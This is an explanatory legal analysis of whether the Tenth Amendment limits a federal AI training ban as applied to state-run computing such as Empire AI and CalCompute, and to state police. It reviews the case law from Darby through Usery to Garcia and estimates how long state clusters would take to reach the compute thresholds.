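# Tenth Amendment limits on a federal AI training ban: state-run computing and state officials

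## A federal training ban and the two Tenth Amendment questions it raises

A training ban is a federal statute that would forbid anyone in the United States to train an AI model above a stated amount of computation or capability. Congress has not passed one. The closest current proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced in September 2026. A ban would mostly concern a handful of companies, but states run computers too. New York has Empire AI, a computing consortium of universities, and California plans a public cluster called CalCompute. States and their cities and counties also employ most of the country's police. A ban therefore raises two Tenth Amendment questions: whether Congress can forbid a state to train a model, and whether Congress can make a state help stop other people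 from training one.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of their bill, propose that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. They define that as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They had apparently narrowed the first half of the definition by the time they introduced the bill on September 23, since Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a system that "exceeds" human ability rather than one that matches or exceeds it.

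The bill's other main prohibition would take effect sooner, stopping work on "advanced" AI at once. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the sponsors draw that line at 10^25 training operations. An operation, usually called a FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic by a computer, and the total number of operations is the standard measure of a training run's size. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Firms would also have to submit plans before development and get the department's approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

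Individuals who break these rules could spend up to 20 years in prison. Entities would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams describes as losing the right to do business. It is hard to see how that penalty would apply to a state university.

What the bill would mean for states is less clear. The sponsors' summary does not define "person" or "entity", and neither it nor the release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions states. The answer depends heavily on the definitions in the bill itself, S. 5493. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a hostile account of the introduced text, reports that no person may "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The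 first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, in Roll Call's account, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Reason complains that, by the sponsors' own description, AI already in use has some of these traits. The list of verbs matters more for states. "Possess" would cover a public university that keeps a copy of a model on its own machines, and "fund" would cover a legislature that appropriates money for a cluster where someone trains one. But the ban covers these activities only if a state is a "person". The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for common words in federal statutes, lists individuals and various kinds of company under "person" but not governments, and the Supreme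 Court presumes that the word alone does not include a sovereign. Unless S. 5493 or its context clearly indicates otherwise, a state would have a good argument that it is not a "person" under the bill.

The sponsors' plan appears to leave enforcement entirely to the federal government. The new department would monitor frontier systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Neither the summary nor the press release gives state officials any role.

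Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. No federal frontier-AI proposal had become law by early December 2026. Sanders's separate bill for a moratorium on new data centers (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to the Commerce Committee in March. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a House discussion draft, which Axios' *AI+ Government* covered in June.

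### The Tenth Amendment, from Darby to the present

The Tenth Amendment, ratified in 1791, reads: "The powers not delegated to the United States by the Constitution ..."

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, most of them in Article I, Section 8. Taken literally, the Tenth Amendment leaves whatever is not on that list to the states or the people. It does not list state activities that Congress must leave alone.

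For a time the Supreme Court treated the Tenth Amendment as if it did. In Hammer v. Dagenhart (1918), the Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods across state lines from factories that used child labor, partly because, in its view, the Amendment reserved the regulation of factory work to the states. Justice William Day's opinion referred to powers "not expressly delegated" to the national government. The drafters of the Amendment had left out the word "expressly", which comes from the Articles of Confederation, the charter that the Constitution replaced.

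United States v. Darby (1941) overruled Hammer. Federal prosecutors had charged Fred Darby, who ran a lumber business in Georgia, with paying his workers less than the new Fair Labor Standards Act required. The Court unanimously upheld the Act. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that the Amendment "states but a truism that all is retained which has not been ...". On this reading, the Amendment places no separate limit on Congress, because a law within Congress's constitutional powers does not intrude on the reserved ones, and a law outside those powers is already invalid.

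Darby was a private employer, so his case did not settle what happens when Congress uses a power it plainly has to regulate a state government. The modern Court's approach comes from New York v. United States (1992), a dispute over radioactive waste. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the Darby decision about the Amendment's text, calling it "essentially a tautology", but held that the Amendment confirms limits on federal power that come from elsewhere in the Constitution. Those limits come mostly from the Constitution's structure. It presupposes states with their own legislatures, officers and voters, and it gives Congress power to make laws for people but lists no power to give orders to state governments. From this the Court has inferred a rule against commandeering, which is a federal order that a state legislate, refrain from legislating, or use its officials to carry out a federal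 program.

So a state that pleads a "Tenth Amendment violation" today is usually relying on an inference from the whole Constitution rather than on the Amendment's 28 words. The Amendment has become the customary label for that inference. A court therefore can't reject a commandeering claim just by quoting Darby, or uphold one on the Amendment's text alone.

### The Supremacy Clause and preemption

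The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes the Constitution, federal statutes "made in Pursuance thereof" and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land". State judges must apply them even when their own state's law conflicts.

The words "in Pursuance thereof" mean that a federal statute prevails over state law only if Congress had the power to pass it. The clause therefore cannot show that a statute is valid, so someone defending a federal order to state police has to find the authority for that order elsewhere.

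Preemption is the displacement of state law by a valid federal law that conflicts with it or is meant to replace it. It can happen in three ways:

- Congress can write it into the statute. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, as Axios described it, would override some state AI laws.
- Congress can regulate a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. The Supreme Court reached roughly that conclusion about nuclear safety in 1983.
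- A state law can conflict with a federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law stands in the way of what Congress was trying to do.

If Congress banned training above 10^25 operations and a state then passed a law issuing permits for runs of that size, the permits would have no legal effect, because a state cannot license what federal law forbids. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish safety frameworks. A developer could obey both SB 53 and the ban, so the two do not directly conflict, and SB 53 would survive unless Congress had expressly replaced it or taken over the whole field of regulation.

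When federal law preempts a state statute in this way, the statute stops having effect without any legislator having to vote or any official having to act. The Supreme Court relied on this feature in Murphy v. NCAA (2018), a sports betting case, to distinguish preemption from commandeering.

### Assuming that Congress can ban private training

The two Tenth Amendment questions matter only if Congress has the power to ban training by private companies. That power would naturally come from its authority to regulate commerce among the states, and the case for it is fairly strong. Chips, data and customers all cross state lines, and in Gonzales v. Raich (2005) the Supreme Court let Congress forbid marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use. A private lab would still challenge the ban. It might argue that a model that never leaves the building is not commerce, or that the First Amendment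 protects model weights (the numbers that training produces) as speech.

Those are serious arguments, but neither depends on anything special about states. If the ban exceeded the commerce power, it would bind neither OpenAI nor the University of California. The questions specific to states arise only if the ban is valid against OpenAI, so the rest of this analysis assumes that it is.

### The state as operator and the state as enforcer

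If engineers at a state university start a training run above the federal limit, the state is doing something a company might do, and the ban applies to both in the same terms. The question is whether the state is exempt because it is a state. The main reason to think it is not is Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985), in which the Court applied the wage law from Darby to a city's transit workers.

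A different question arises if the training run is at a private data center outside Albany and a federal statute orders New York's state troopers to shut it down. Congress would then be using the state's police to enforce federal law, rather than regulating training done by the state itself. The main reason to think Congress cannot do this is Printz v. United States (1997), in which the Court struck down a federal requirement that local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers.

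The better test for separating the two questions is whether the federal law applies to the state as someone who carries on the regulated activity or as a government with power over others who do. Whether state employees have to do anything doesn't work as a test, because complying with any law takes effort. If Congress may ban the university's training run, state employees will have to switch off the machines, and perhaps keep records and fill in federal forms. Some duties are hard to classify under the better test. For example, a federal AI agency may want data that a state utility commission holds about large electricity users, and handing over data demands much less of state officials than raiding a building does.

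### The example bill

The Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, leaves the first question to the meaning of "person" and hardly touches the second. An imaginary statute with six clauses, the example bill, raises both of them squarely:

- (A) No person, including a state or any of its agencies, may train an AI model above the threshold.
- (B) Violators face federal inspection, injunctions, fines and prison.
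- (C) State and local police shall inspect suspected sites and close unlawful ones.
- (D) No state may license or authorize training that this Act forbids.
- (E) Owners of large computing clusters shall register them with the federal government, and state utility regulators shall report large power loads.
- (F) A state that refuses to help enforce this Act loses its federal research money.

The threshold could be 10^25 operations, as in the real bill, or some other figure. The choice affects which clusters the ban covers but makes little difference to the constitutional argument.

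Clause A names states explicitly, so there is no doubt about whether "person" includes them. The remaining question is whether Congress may apply the ban to them. Clause B takes its prison terms from the real bill and adds the usual federal enforcement tools. These look routine for other violators, but a state cannot be imprisoned and can claim immunity from some lawsuits.

Clause C orders state and local government officers to carry out a duty that no private party could have. Clause D is harder to classify. A court could read it as plain preemption, meaning that a state permit is no defense to a federal charge. A court could also read it as an order to state legislatures about what they may enact, and the two readings may well lead to opposite results. Clause E combines a duty on everyone who owns a large cluster, public or private, with a duty that falls only on state regulators.

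Clause F is a spending condition, a requirement that a state accepts in return for federal money. It doesn't order states to do anything, but a state that refuses gives up the money. Congress can often use such conditions to get states to do what it cannot order them to do, though the Supreme Court has limited how much pressure it may apply.

A court could strike down one of the six clauses and leave the others in force. When a court finds part of a statute unconstitutional, it normally asks whether Congress would have wanted the rest without it, and it often concludes that Congress would have. In New York v. United States the Court struck down one provision of the radioactive waste law and kept the others, but in Murphy it struck down the entire sports betting statute. A careful drafter would therefore add a seventh clause stating that the ban in A remains in force even if the order to the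 police in C is struck down.

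## State-run computing: Empire AI, CalCompute and what a ban would catch

Clause A of the example bill forbids states from training AI models above the threshold. The effect depends on what computers states have. CalCompute is still only a plan, but Empire AI is running, and several public universities elsewhere have machines of similar size or larger. The existing machines are small compared with the data centers of the leading AI companies, so a ban might not affect them unless Congress sets the threshold fairly low.

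### Empire AI

Empire AI is a New York nonprofit corporation that provides computing to academic researchers. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024. Its board includes representatives of the state and the member universities, and its chairman is Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg. Empire AI has ten members, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (State University of New York, 2026). The State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY) are public. The other eight are private: Columbia, Cornell, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the Rochester Institute of Technology, the University of Rochester, Mount Sinai's Icahn School of Medicine, and the Flatiron Institute, part of the Simons Foundation, a science charity.

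Most of Empire AI's money comes from New York State. Hochul's office puts the total public and private funding at more than $500 million. The state initially offered up to $275 million, and Empire AI reports that the fiscal 2026 budget added $90 million. If the state pays both sums in full, it will cover roughly 70% of the total.

The consortium is building its computers in three stages. Alpha, which the Simons Foundation donated, began operating in October 2024. Beta, which cost $40 million, came online in August 2026 at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus. It has 288 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI training. UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026) reports that Beta has 11 times Alpha's training capacity. The permanent center, Gamma, is under construction at the same university and should be finished by the end of 2027, about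 a year later than Empire AI once planned. HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025), a consultancy report for the group Friends of Empire AI, projects that Gamma will be at least five times as capable as Alpha and Beta.

Most of the people who use these machines do not work for the state. HR&A counted 139 research projects on Alpha by November 2025. The public universities, SUNY and CUNY, had 22 and 11 of them, while Columbia alone had 34. About three-quarters came from private institutions, which a training ban would cover whether or not it could bind New York.

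### CalCompute

CalCompute does not exist yet. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, provides for a 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to design a public computing cluster, but does not authorize the purchase of any computers. The consortium would have until January 1, 2027 to send the Legislature a report on the cluster's cost, governance and permitted users, and would then dissolve. SB 53 describes CalCompute as a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place it within the University of California.

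Even the planning for CalCompute depends on funding, because the CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only when the Legislature appropriates money for it. The Legislature apparently has not done so. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for an April hearing, lists only one SB 53 request, from the Department of Technology, for one manager and $360,000 to carry out its other duties under the law. The May budget revision left out CalCompute, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues*, which summarizes the enacted budget, includes $1 million for Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, but does not mention funding for CalCompute.

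A volunteer group has taken over the work. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that an independent organization already working with the agency formed a consortium itself, with the agency's blessing. The group includes Empire AI and researchers from seven California universities, and it plans to finish its report by the statutory deadline. But without an appropriation, the official consortium that SB 53 describes does not legally exist, and Romo's group does not legally replace it.

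The agency still wants the cluster, and in November it recommended a publicly owned and operated CalCompute that independent researchers could use to test advanced AI systems. A surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verifiers would fund it. A training ban would not affect most of that testing, but the Sanders–Casar bill's separate prohibition on possessing certain systems might. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the University of California is also considering its own alternatives to commercial AI but has made no formal proposal.

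### How long a state machine would take to reach the threshold

A threshold in operations matters for a cluster only if the cluster could reach it in a time someone would be willing to wait. Calculating that time for Beta requires the speed of its chips. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 of them at 3.6 × 10^17 operations a second, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, at a numerical precision common in training. That rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that large training runs rarely use. Without it, each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second.

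No training run keeps every chip busy all the time, because chips wait for data and for each other. Forty percent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. A day has 86,400 seconds, so Beta's daily output is:

288 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 operations

Gamma's hardware is less certain. If "five times as capable" means five times the combined training speed of Alpha and Beta, Gamma would do about 1.4 × 10^23 operations a day. The table compares both machines with thresholds from one statute and two proposals. The lower three come from a draft international agreement that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, published in November 2025. "Post-training" means further training of an existing model.

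| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | All of Beta | All of Gamma (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | SB 53's definition of a frontier model | 11 years | 2 years |
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | 13 months | 10 to 11 weeks |
| 10^24 | Draft agreement: ban on training | 40 days | 7 days |
| 10^23 | Draft agreement: ban on post-training | 4 days | 18 hours |
| 10^22 | Draft agreement: monitoring of training begins | 10 hours | 2 hours |

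These times could be off by a factor of about two. Training at lower numerical precision, which is increasingly common, would roughly halve them. They also assume one project has the whole machine to itself, but more than 300 projects were waiting for Beta when it opened.

A ban at 10^26 operations would therefore make no difference to Empire AI for now. A ban at 10^25 would make little difference to Beta, because a run that size would occupy the whole machine for 13 months and the consortium is very unlikely to turn every other researcher away for that long. But it could rule out an ambitious project on Gamma. A ban at 10^24 would forbid a training run that Beta could finish in 40 days. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, which would take Beta less than two weeks.

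Other states have larger machines. The University of Florida's HiPerGator has 504 Blackwell GPUs, although Hochul's office calls Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, part of the University of Texas at Austin, has announced Horizon, a system with about 4,000, paid for by the National Science Foundation. On the same assumptions, Horizon would reach 10^25 operations in a month and 10^26 in just under ten months. If any state university machine tests a ban at the Sanders–Casar line, it will more likely be in Texas than in New York.

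How a ban counts operations could matter more than where it sets the limit. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, which is a form of post-training. Suppose a ban at 10^25 operations did the same, and a researcher in Buffalo downloaded a model that a company had trained with 2 × 10^25. An afternoon of fine-tuning could put the researcher over the limit. SB 53 avoids this by imposing its duties only on developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold, and the draft agreement avoids it by setting a separate limit for post-training. A ban that copied SB 53's counting rule without its definition of a developer would cover much ordinary university research.

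Capability thresholds don't depend on the size of the machine, so a rule like the Sanders–Casar ban on possessing certain models could apply even to a small departmental cluster.

Registration duties would also reach far more state-run computers than the ban itself. The draft agreement would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the generation before Blackwell. Empire AI's Beta has roughly the raw speed of 700 H100s. Clause E of the example bill makes owners register large clusters, so Empire AI would probably have to register long before it had a model that anyone wanted to prohibit.

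### Which of these bodies is legally the state

State funding alone does not make a computer's operator part of the state. Courts usually decide this by asking whether a body is an "arm of the state", meaning its ties to the state are so close that it shares the state's sovereign immunity. This immunity protects a state from suits it hasn't consented to, but not from suits by the United States. The Justice Department could therefore sue to enforce a ban against any of these bodies, whatever their status.

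An operator's status as an arm of the state also affects whether private parties could sue it, if Congress let them help enforce the ban. It may affect whether a ban on any "person" covers the operator at all, since courts presume that word excludes states. Lower courts have used the arm-of-the-state test to decide which state-created bodies are "persons" under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. A body that fails the test would probably count as an ordinary corporation, so a ban would apply to it even without mentioning states.

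The Supreme Court revised the test in March 2026 in Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corp* (2026) explains that buses belonging to NJ Transit, New Jersey's public transportation company, had severely injured one man in Philadelphia and another in Manhattan. Each man sued in his home state. Pennsylvania's highest court held that NJ Transit shared New Jersey's immunity, and New York's held that it did not. The Supreme Court agreed with New York's court, 9–0, in an opinion by Justice Sonia Sotomayor that SCOTUSblog's *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation* summarizes.

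New Jersey had a respectable argument. Its legislature created NJ Transit and called it, in a statute that the law firm Dorsey quotes, an "instrumentality of the State exercising public and essential governmental functions". The governor appoints its board and can veto the board's decisions. But the same statute made NJ Transit a separate corporation, "independent of any supervision or control" by the state's transportation department. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Recalibrates Sovereign Immunity for State-Created Entities* (2026), the opinion makes a body's formal legal structure and financial independence the dominant considerations, while a public mission, state funding and state control now count for less.

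A court would first ask whether state law made the body a separate legal person, with its own power to hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It would then ask whether the state is legally liable for the body's debts. In Hess v. Port Authority Trans-Hudson Corporation (1994), the Court denied immunity to a railway run by the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey largely because neither state's treasury would have to pay a judgment against it.

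**Empire AI's corporation** would almost certainly fail this test. It is a separate nonprofit, most of its members are private institutions, and a nonprofit corporation is ordinarily liable for its own debts. The strongest contrary evidence is that the state pays for most of it and has seats on the board, but Galette discounts that kind of evidence.

**SUNY** would probably count as an arm of the state. In Dube v. State University of New York (1990), a federal appeals court held that SUNY shares the state's immunity. Because SUNY is formally a corporation, a challenger could at least reopen the question after Galette. But New York law places SUNY within the state's education system and sends damages claims against it to the Court of Claims, which hears suits against the state itself. Those features tie SUNY to the state much more closely than anything in NJ Transit's statute tied that agency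 to New Jersey.

The **University of California** is a harder case than it would have been a year earlier. Federal courts have treated it as an arm of the state for decades. In Regents of the University of California v. Doe (1997), the Supreme Court let it keep its immunity even though the federal government had agreed to pay any judgment. However, the state constitution puts the university under a corporation, the Regents, which can sue and be sued and is largely free of legislative control. Lawyers challenging the university's immunity will argue that this structure resembles NJ Transit's. They will probably lose because of the university's constitutional status and the weight of precedent, but Galette has strengthened their argument. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Transit Can Be Sued in Other States, Supreme Court Says* (2026) says the ruling could have significant implications for hundreds of state-created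 bodies.

**California's Government Operations Agency** is part of the executive branch and has no separate corporate identity, so a suit against it is clearly a suit against California.

None of this determines who can raise a Tenth Amendment objection. The officers who won in Printz were county sheriffs, even though cities and counties are not arms of the state and have no sovereign immunity. A city police department could object to Clause C of the example bill in the same way.

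These labels are harder to apply to an actual training run. Suppose a Columbia professor uses Beta to train a model above the limit. Columbia is private and Empire AI is probably a private corporation under federal law, so New York is involved in the violation only as funder and landlord. If the professor works for SUNY instead, a state body has arguably done the training, on a machine it doesn't own. Clause A doesn't specify whether "train" refers to the researcher, the university or the owner of the computer, and a real statute would need to settle that.

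California can still choose CalCompute's legal form. If CalCompute were inside the Government Operations Agency, it would certainly be part of the state, and if it were inside the University of California, it very probably would be. If the Legislature set up a separate nonprofit, as New York did, a federal ban could treat CalCompute like any other company.

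## Why Congress may regulate a state that does what private parties do

Clause A of the example bill puts the same duty on states as on everyone else. The Supreme Court has decided cases about such laws since the 1930s. States have won only one on Tenth Amendment grounds, in 1976, and the Court overruled that decision nine years later.

### Scientific instruments, a railroad and school timber

The early case closest to a state supercomputer concerned scientific apparatus that the University of Illinois imported for one of its departments. Earlier tariffs had often exempted schools and colleges, but the Tariff Act of 1922 did not, and in 1927 the university paid about $2,000 in duties. It protested that a state university does the state's work and that the federal government may not tax a state's governmental functions.

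The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in University of Illinois v. United States (1933). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the duty was a regulation of foreign commerce, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control alone. Illinois had no power over imports for the duty to intrude on. Hughes added that Congress could ban the import of an article and that no state could override the ban.

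Because the case turned on foreign commerce, Hughes left open whether a university's functions deserve protection from federal law. The decision bears more directly on importing chips than on training a model in Buffalo, which is not an import. If Congress stopped imports of advanced GPUs, SUNY would have no better claim to a shipment than OpenAI. The same would be true if the state government did the importing. In *Woodward v. United States* (1956), the Customs Court applied the Illinois decision to South Dakota itself, whose state forester had claimed that he owed no duty on an official purchase.

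The leading early decision on domestic commerce is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. California* (1936). California owned the State Belt Railroad, which moved freight cars along the San Francisco waterfront between wharves, factories and the interstate lines. The United States sued the state for a $100 penalty because the railroad had hauled a car with a defective coupler, which the federal Safety Appliance Act prohibited. California did not deny that a private railroad would have owed the penalty. But it ran the line without profit and spent the proceeds on the harbor, so it claimed to be acting as a sovereign.

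Justice Stone, who later wrote Darby, agreed that running a railroad was within the state's reserved powers, but he thought it "unimportant" whether California ran it as a sovereign or as a business. Congress had power over interstate railroads, and a state could no more deny that power than an individual could. He added that a bad coupler is as dangerous on a state's railroad as on a private one. Supporters of a training ban would likewise argue that a dangerous model is as dangerous when a public university trains it as when a private company does.

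Ten years later the dispute was over timber from forest land that Congress had given Washington State to support public schools. At a 1943 auction the Soundview Pulp Company bid $86,335.39 for some of the trees, about $9,000 above the ceiling set by federal wartime price controls. The state constitution required officials to sell to the highest bidder at no less than full market value. Washington accepted that Congress could cap the price of private timber, and even of timber that a state sold as an ordinary business. But this sale paid for schools, and the state argued that Congress could not interfere with an "essential governmental function".

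The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Washington in Case v. Bowles (1946). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Court had already tried to distinguish essential government functions from others in tax cases, and the test had proved unworkable. Overpriced timber from the state would contribute to inflation as much as overpriced timber from anyone else.

Bowles rested on Congress's war power, so a state could argue that it is weak support for a peacetime commerce law. But it shows that a state constitution is no defense to a valid federal law. California could not exempt CalCompute from a training ban by amending its constitution to require the cluster to train large models. The price control statute's definition of "person", which included the United States and "any other government", is also useful for drafting clause A.

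### The wage cases and the reversal of 1976

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, the wage law at issue in Darby, originally exempted states. In 1966 Congress removed the exemption for public hospitals, schools and universities. Maryland sued, and 27 other states joined, arguing that Congress was interfering with sovereign functions while claiming to regulate commerce.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the extension of federal minimum wage and overtime rules to state hospitals and schools by six votes to two in Maryland v. Wirtz (1968). Hospitals and schools buy much of what they use from other states, and strikes over pay would interrupt that trade. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the Court would not exempt enterprises "indistinguishable in their effect on commerce from private businesses" just because states ran them.

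Harlan also stressed that the law required little of the states. It regulated pay and hours and otherwise left them to teach students and treat patients as they liked. New York could fairly cite this passage against a training ban, which would forbid a university to do certain research. The argument probably wouldn't win the case, because Harlan treated United States v. California as controlling, and the Safety Appliance Act, the law at issue in that case, had forbidden the state's conduct outright.

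Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, asked whether the majority's reasoning would let Congress make states build highways for interstate travelers, or quadruple their police forces to prevent riots that would hurt commerce. Today the rule against commandeering would probably block both orders, since they would tell states how to govern. Douglas had reason to worry in 1968 because the Court had not yet announced that rule.

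The next case arose from temporary federal wage controls meant to curb inflation. Ohio gave nearly 65,000 state employees a 10.6% raise, but the federal Pay Board, which administered the controls, allowed only 7%. In Fry v. United States (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the board. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that state and local governments employed 14% of the country's workers, so exempting them would have drastically weakened the controls.

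Supporters of a training ban could not make quite the same argument, because states own only a tiny share of the country's AI computing. They would do better to argue that exempting states would attract companies trying to get around the ban. A company barred from training a model on its own machines might offer to build a bigger cluster for a state university and train the model there.

In a footnote in Fry, Marshall conceded that the Tenth Amendment was "not without significance", since Congress may not impair the states' "ability to function effectively in a federal system". Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, went much further. He compared a state to a person who admits that Congress has power over commerce but claims that the First Amendment limits how Congress uses it. Rehnquist believed that states have a similar right against federal regulation.

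Congress extended the wage law to almost all state and local employees in 1974, and cities and states complained of the cost. California said the overtime rules had made it cut its highway patrol academy's program from 2,080 hours to 960. In National League of Cities v. Usery (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the extension by five votes to four and overruled Wirtz. Justice Rehnquist, who had been in dissent a year earlier, wrote the majority opinion.

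Rehnquist accepted that Congress could set wages for private employers. But he held that it could not use the same power to displace states' decisions about how to run "traditional governmental functions", such as fire prevention, police protection, sanitation, public health and parks. He called Stone's remark that a state has no more defense than an individual "simply wrong". He did not overturn the results in the railroad and timber cases, because running a railroad was not an integral part of government and the timber case, Bowles, concerned the war power.

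Justice Harry Blackmun cast the fifth vote. He was "not untroubled by certain possible implications" of the opinion, but joined it on the understanding that courts would weigh the federal interest against the state's. He thought environmental rules, for instance, could still bind state facilities.

If Usery were still the law, nobody could be sure that clause A bound SUNY. Rehnquist counted schools among the services that states traditionally provide, so a public university would start from a strong position. The parties would dispute whether a supercomputer belongs with the university's teaching and research or is more like California's railroad. Even if New York won that point, a court could uphold the ban under Blackmun's approach by finding the danger serious enough.

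### How courts struggled to identify traditional functions

New York found the Usery test hard to apply to a commuter railroad. Private owners had run the Long Island Rail Road for 132 years before the state bought it in 1966. For the next 13 years, the railroad bargained with its unions under the federal Railway Labor Act, which permits strikes after long cooling-off periods. In February 1980, with a strike days away, the state converted the railroad from a stock corporation into a public benefit corporation, apparently hoping to bring the workers under New York's Taylor Law, which bans strikes by public employees.

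A federal appeals court agreed with New York that the railroad was an integral part of state government, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in United Transportation Union v. Long Island Rail Road (1982). By then the Court had turned Usery into a three-part test. A state had to show that the federal law regulated "States as States", that it addressed indisputable attributes of state sovereignty, and that compliance would directly impair the state's ability to organize its traditional functions. Even then, the state could lose if the federal interest was strong enough.

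The railroad's Tenth Amendment claim failed because running trains was not a traditional function of government. Chief Justice Warren Burger denied that the Court was taking a "static historical view", but most of his reasons were historical. Private companies had usually run railroads, and Congress had regulated them for nearly a century. He also wrote that states could not erode federal authority by acquiring private businesses.

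That warning would have weakened a state's case on AI even while Usery was in force. Private companies train nearly all of the largest models, and a state that bought one of those companies would struggle to call its work a traditional function of government. But Burger's argument about a century of federal regulation would not help Congress with AI, which it has barely regulated.

Other courts had no long federal history to rely on, and their results were hard to reconcile. They decided that licensing drivers was a protected function but regulating traffic on public roads was not, and that operating a city airport was protected but regulating air transportation was not. Judges could apply the test to obvious cases such as firefighting, but it helped little with anything newer or more commercial.

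### Garcia and the protection of states through Congress

The Supreme Court took up the problem again in Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority (1985). San Antonio had bought its bus company from private owners in 1959, and by the 1980s local governments ran most of the country's public transportation. Joe Garcia, who worked for the transit authority, claimed overtime pay under the federal wage law. A federal trial court held that local transit was a traditional function and that the authority did not have to obey the law. The Supreme Court noted that three federal appeals courts and one state appellate court had reached the opposite conclusion.

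Before hearing the case a second time, the justices asked the lawyers whether the Court should reconsider Usery. The Justice Department, which was defending the wage law, asked the Court only to clarify Usery and called its main principle "sound and enduring constitutional doctrine". The Court overruled Usery anyway, by five votes to four, with Blackmun changing sides and writing the opinion.

He began with the word "traditional". If courts looked only at history, they would deny protection to anything new, and they would have no principled way to decide how long a state must have done something before it was protected. Asking which services only a government can provide would not work either, because private firms can provide almost any service. The Court had already tried to separate governmental from commercial activities in tax cases, and had given up.

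Blackmun's more basic objection was that any such test would have unelected federal judges decide which state activities were important enough to protect. He also thought this was bad for the states, which should be free to take on whatever functions their citizens want.

Blackmun wrote that states would find protection mainly in Congress. Every state has two senators, and states influence how voters choose the House and the president. As evidence that this works, he pointed to the large federal grants states had obtained and the many federal statutes that exempted them. He thought a court should step in only to correct a failure in that political process, or perhaps to enforce some other limit that the Constitution's structure imposes, though he declined to say what such a limit might be. The wage law raised no such problem, since it gave the transit authority the same duties as hundreds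 of thousands of other employers.

The four dissenters thought this left Congress as the judge of its own powers. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that deciding the limits of federal power was the courts' job. He doubted that members of Congress would protect state governments, because they come from the states but belong to the federal government once in office. Since the Seventeenth Amendment took effect in 1913, voters rather than state legislatures have chosen senators. Justice O'Connor argued that Congress's commerce power had grown to reach almost everything states do, so states needed a limit that courts would enforce. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* quotes her complaint that the majority "surveys the battle scene of federalism, and sounds a retreat". Rehnquist predicted that his view would one day command a majority again.

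Later events gave each side some support. In November 1985, less than nine months after the decision, Congress responded to the states' requests for relief, as Blackmun would have expected. It amended the wage law to let state and local employers give workers extra time off instead of overtime pay. The dissenters had wanted limits that courts could enforce, and in 1992 one of them, O'Connor, wrote the opinion in New York v. United States that struck down an order to state governments in a radioactive waste law. She left Garcia in place, explaining that the waste law did not subject states to the same legislation as private parties.

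Under Garcia, a state's best chance of an exemption from a training ban is to seek one from Congress. Governors and university presidents could request an exemption for academic research, and Congress might well agree. If it refused, the importance of the research would not give them grounds for a constitutional challenge.

### Bearer bonds and drivers' records

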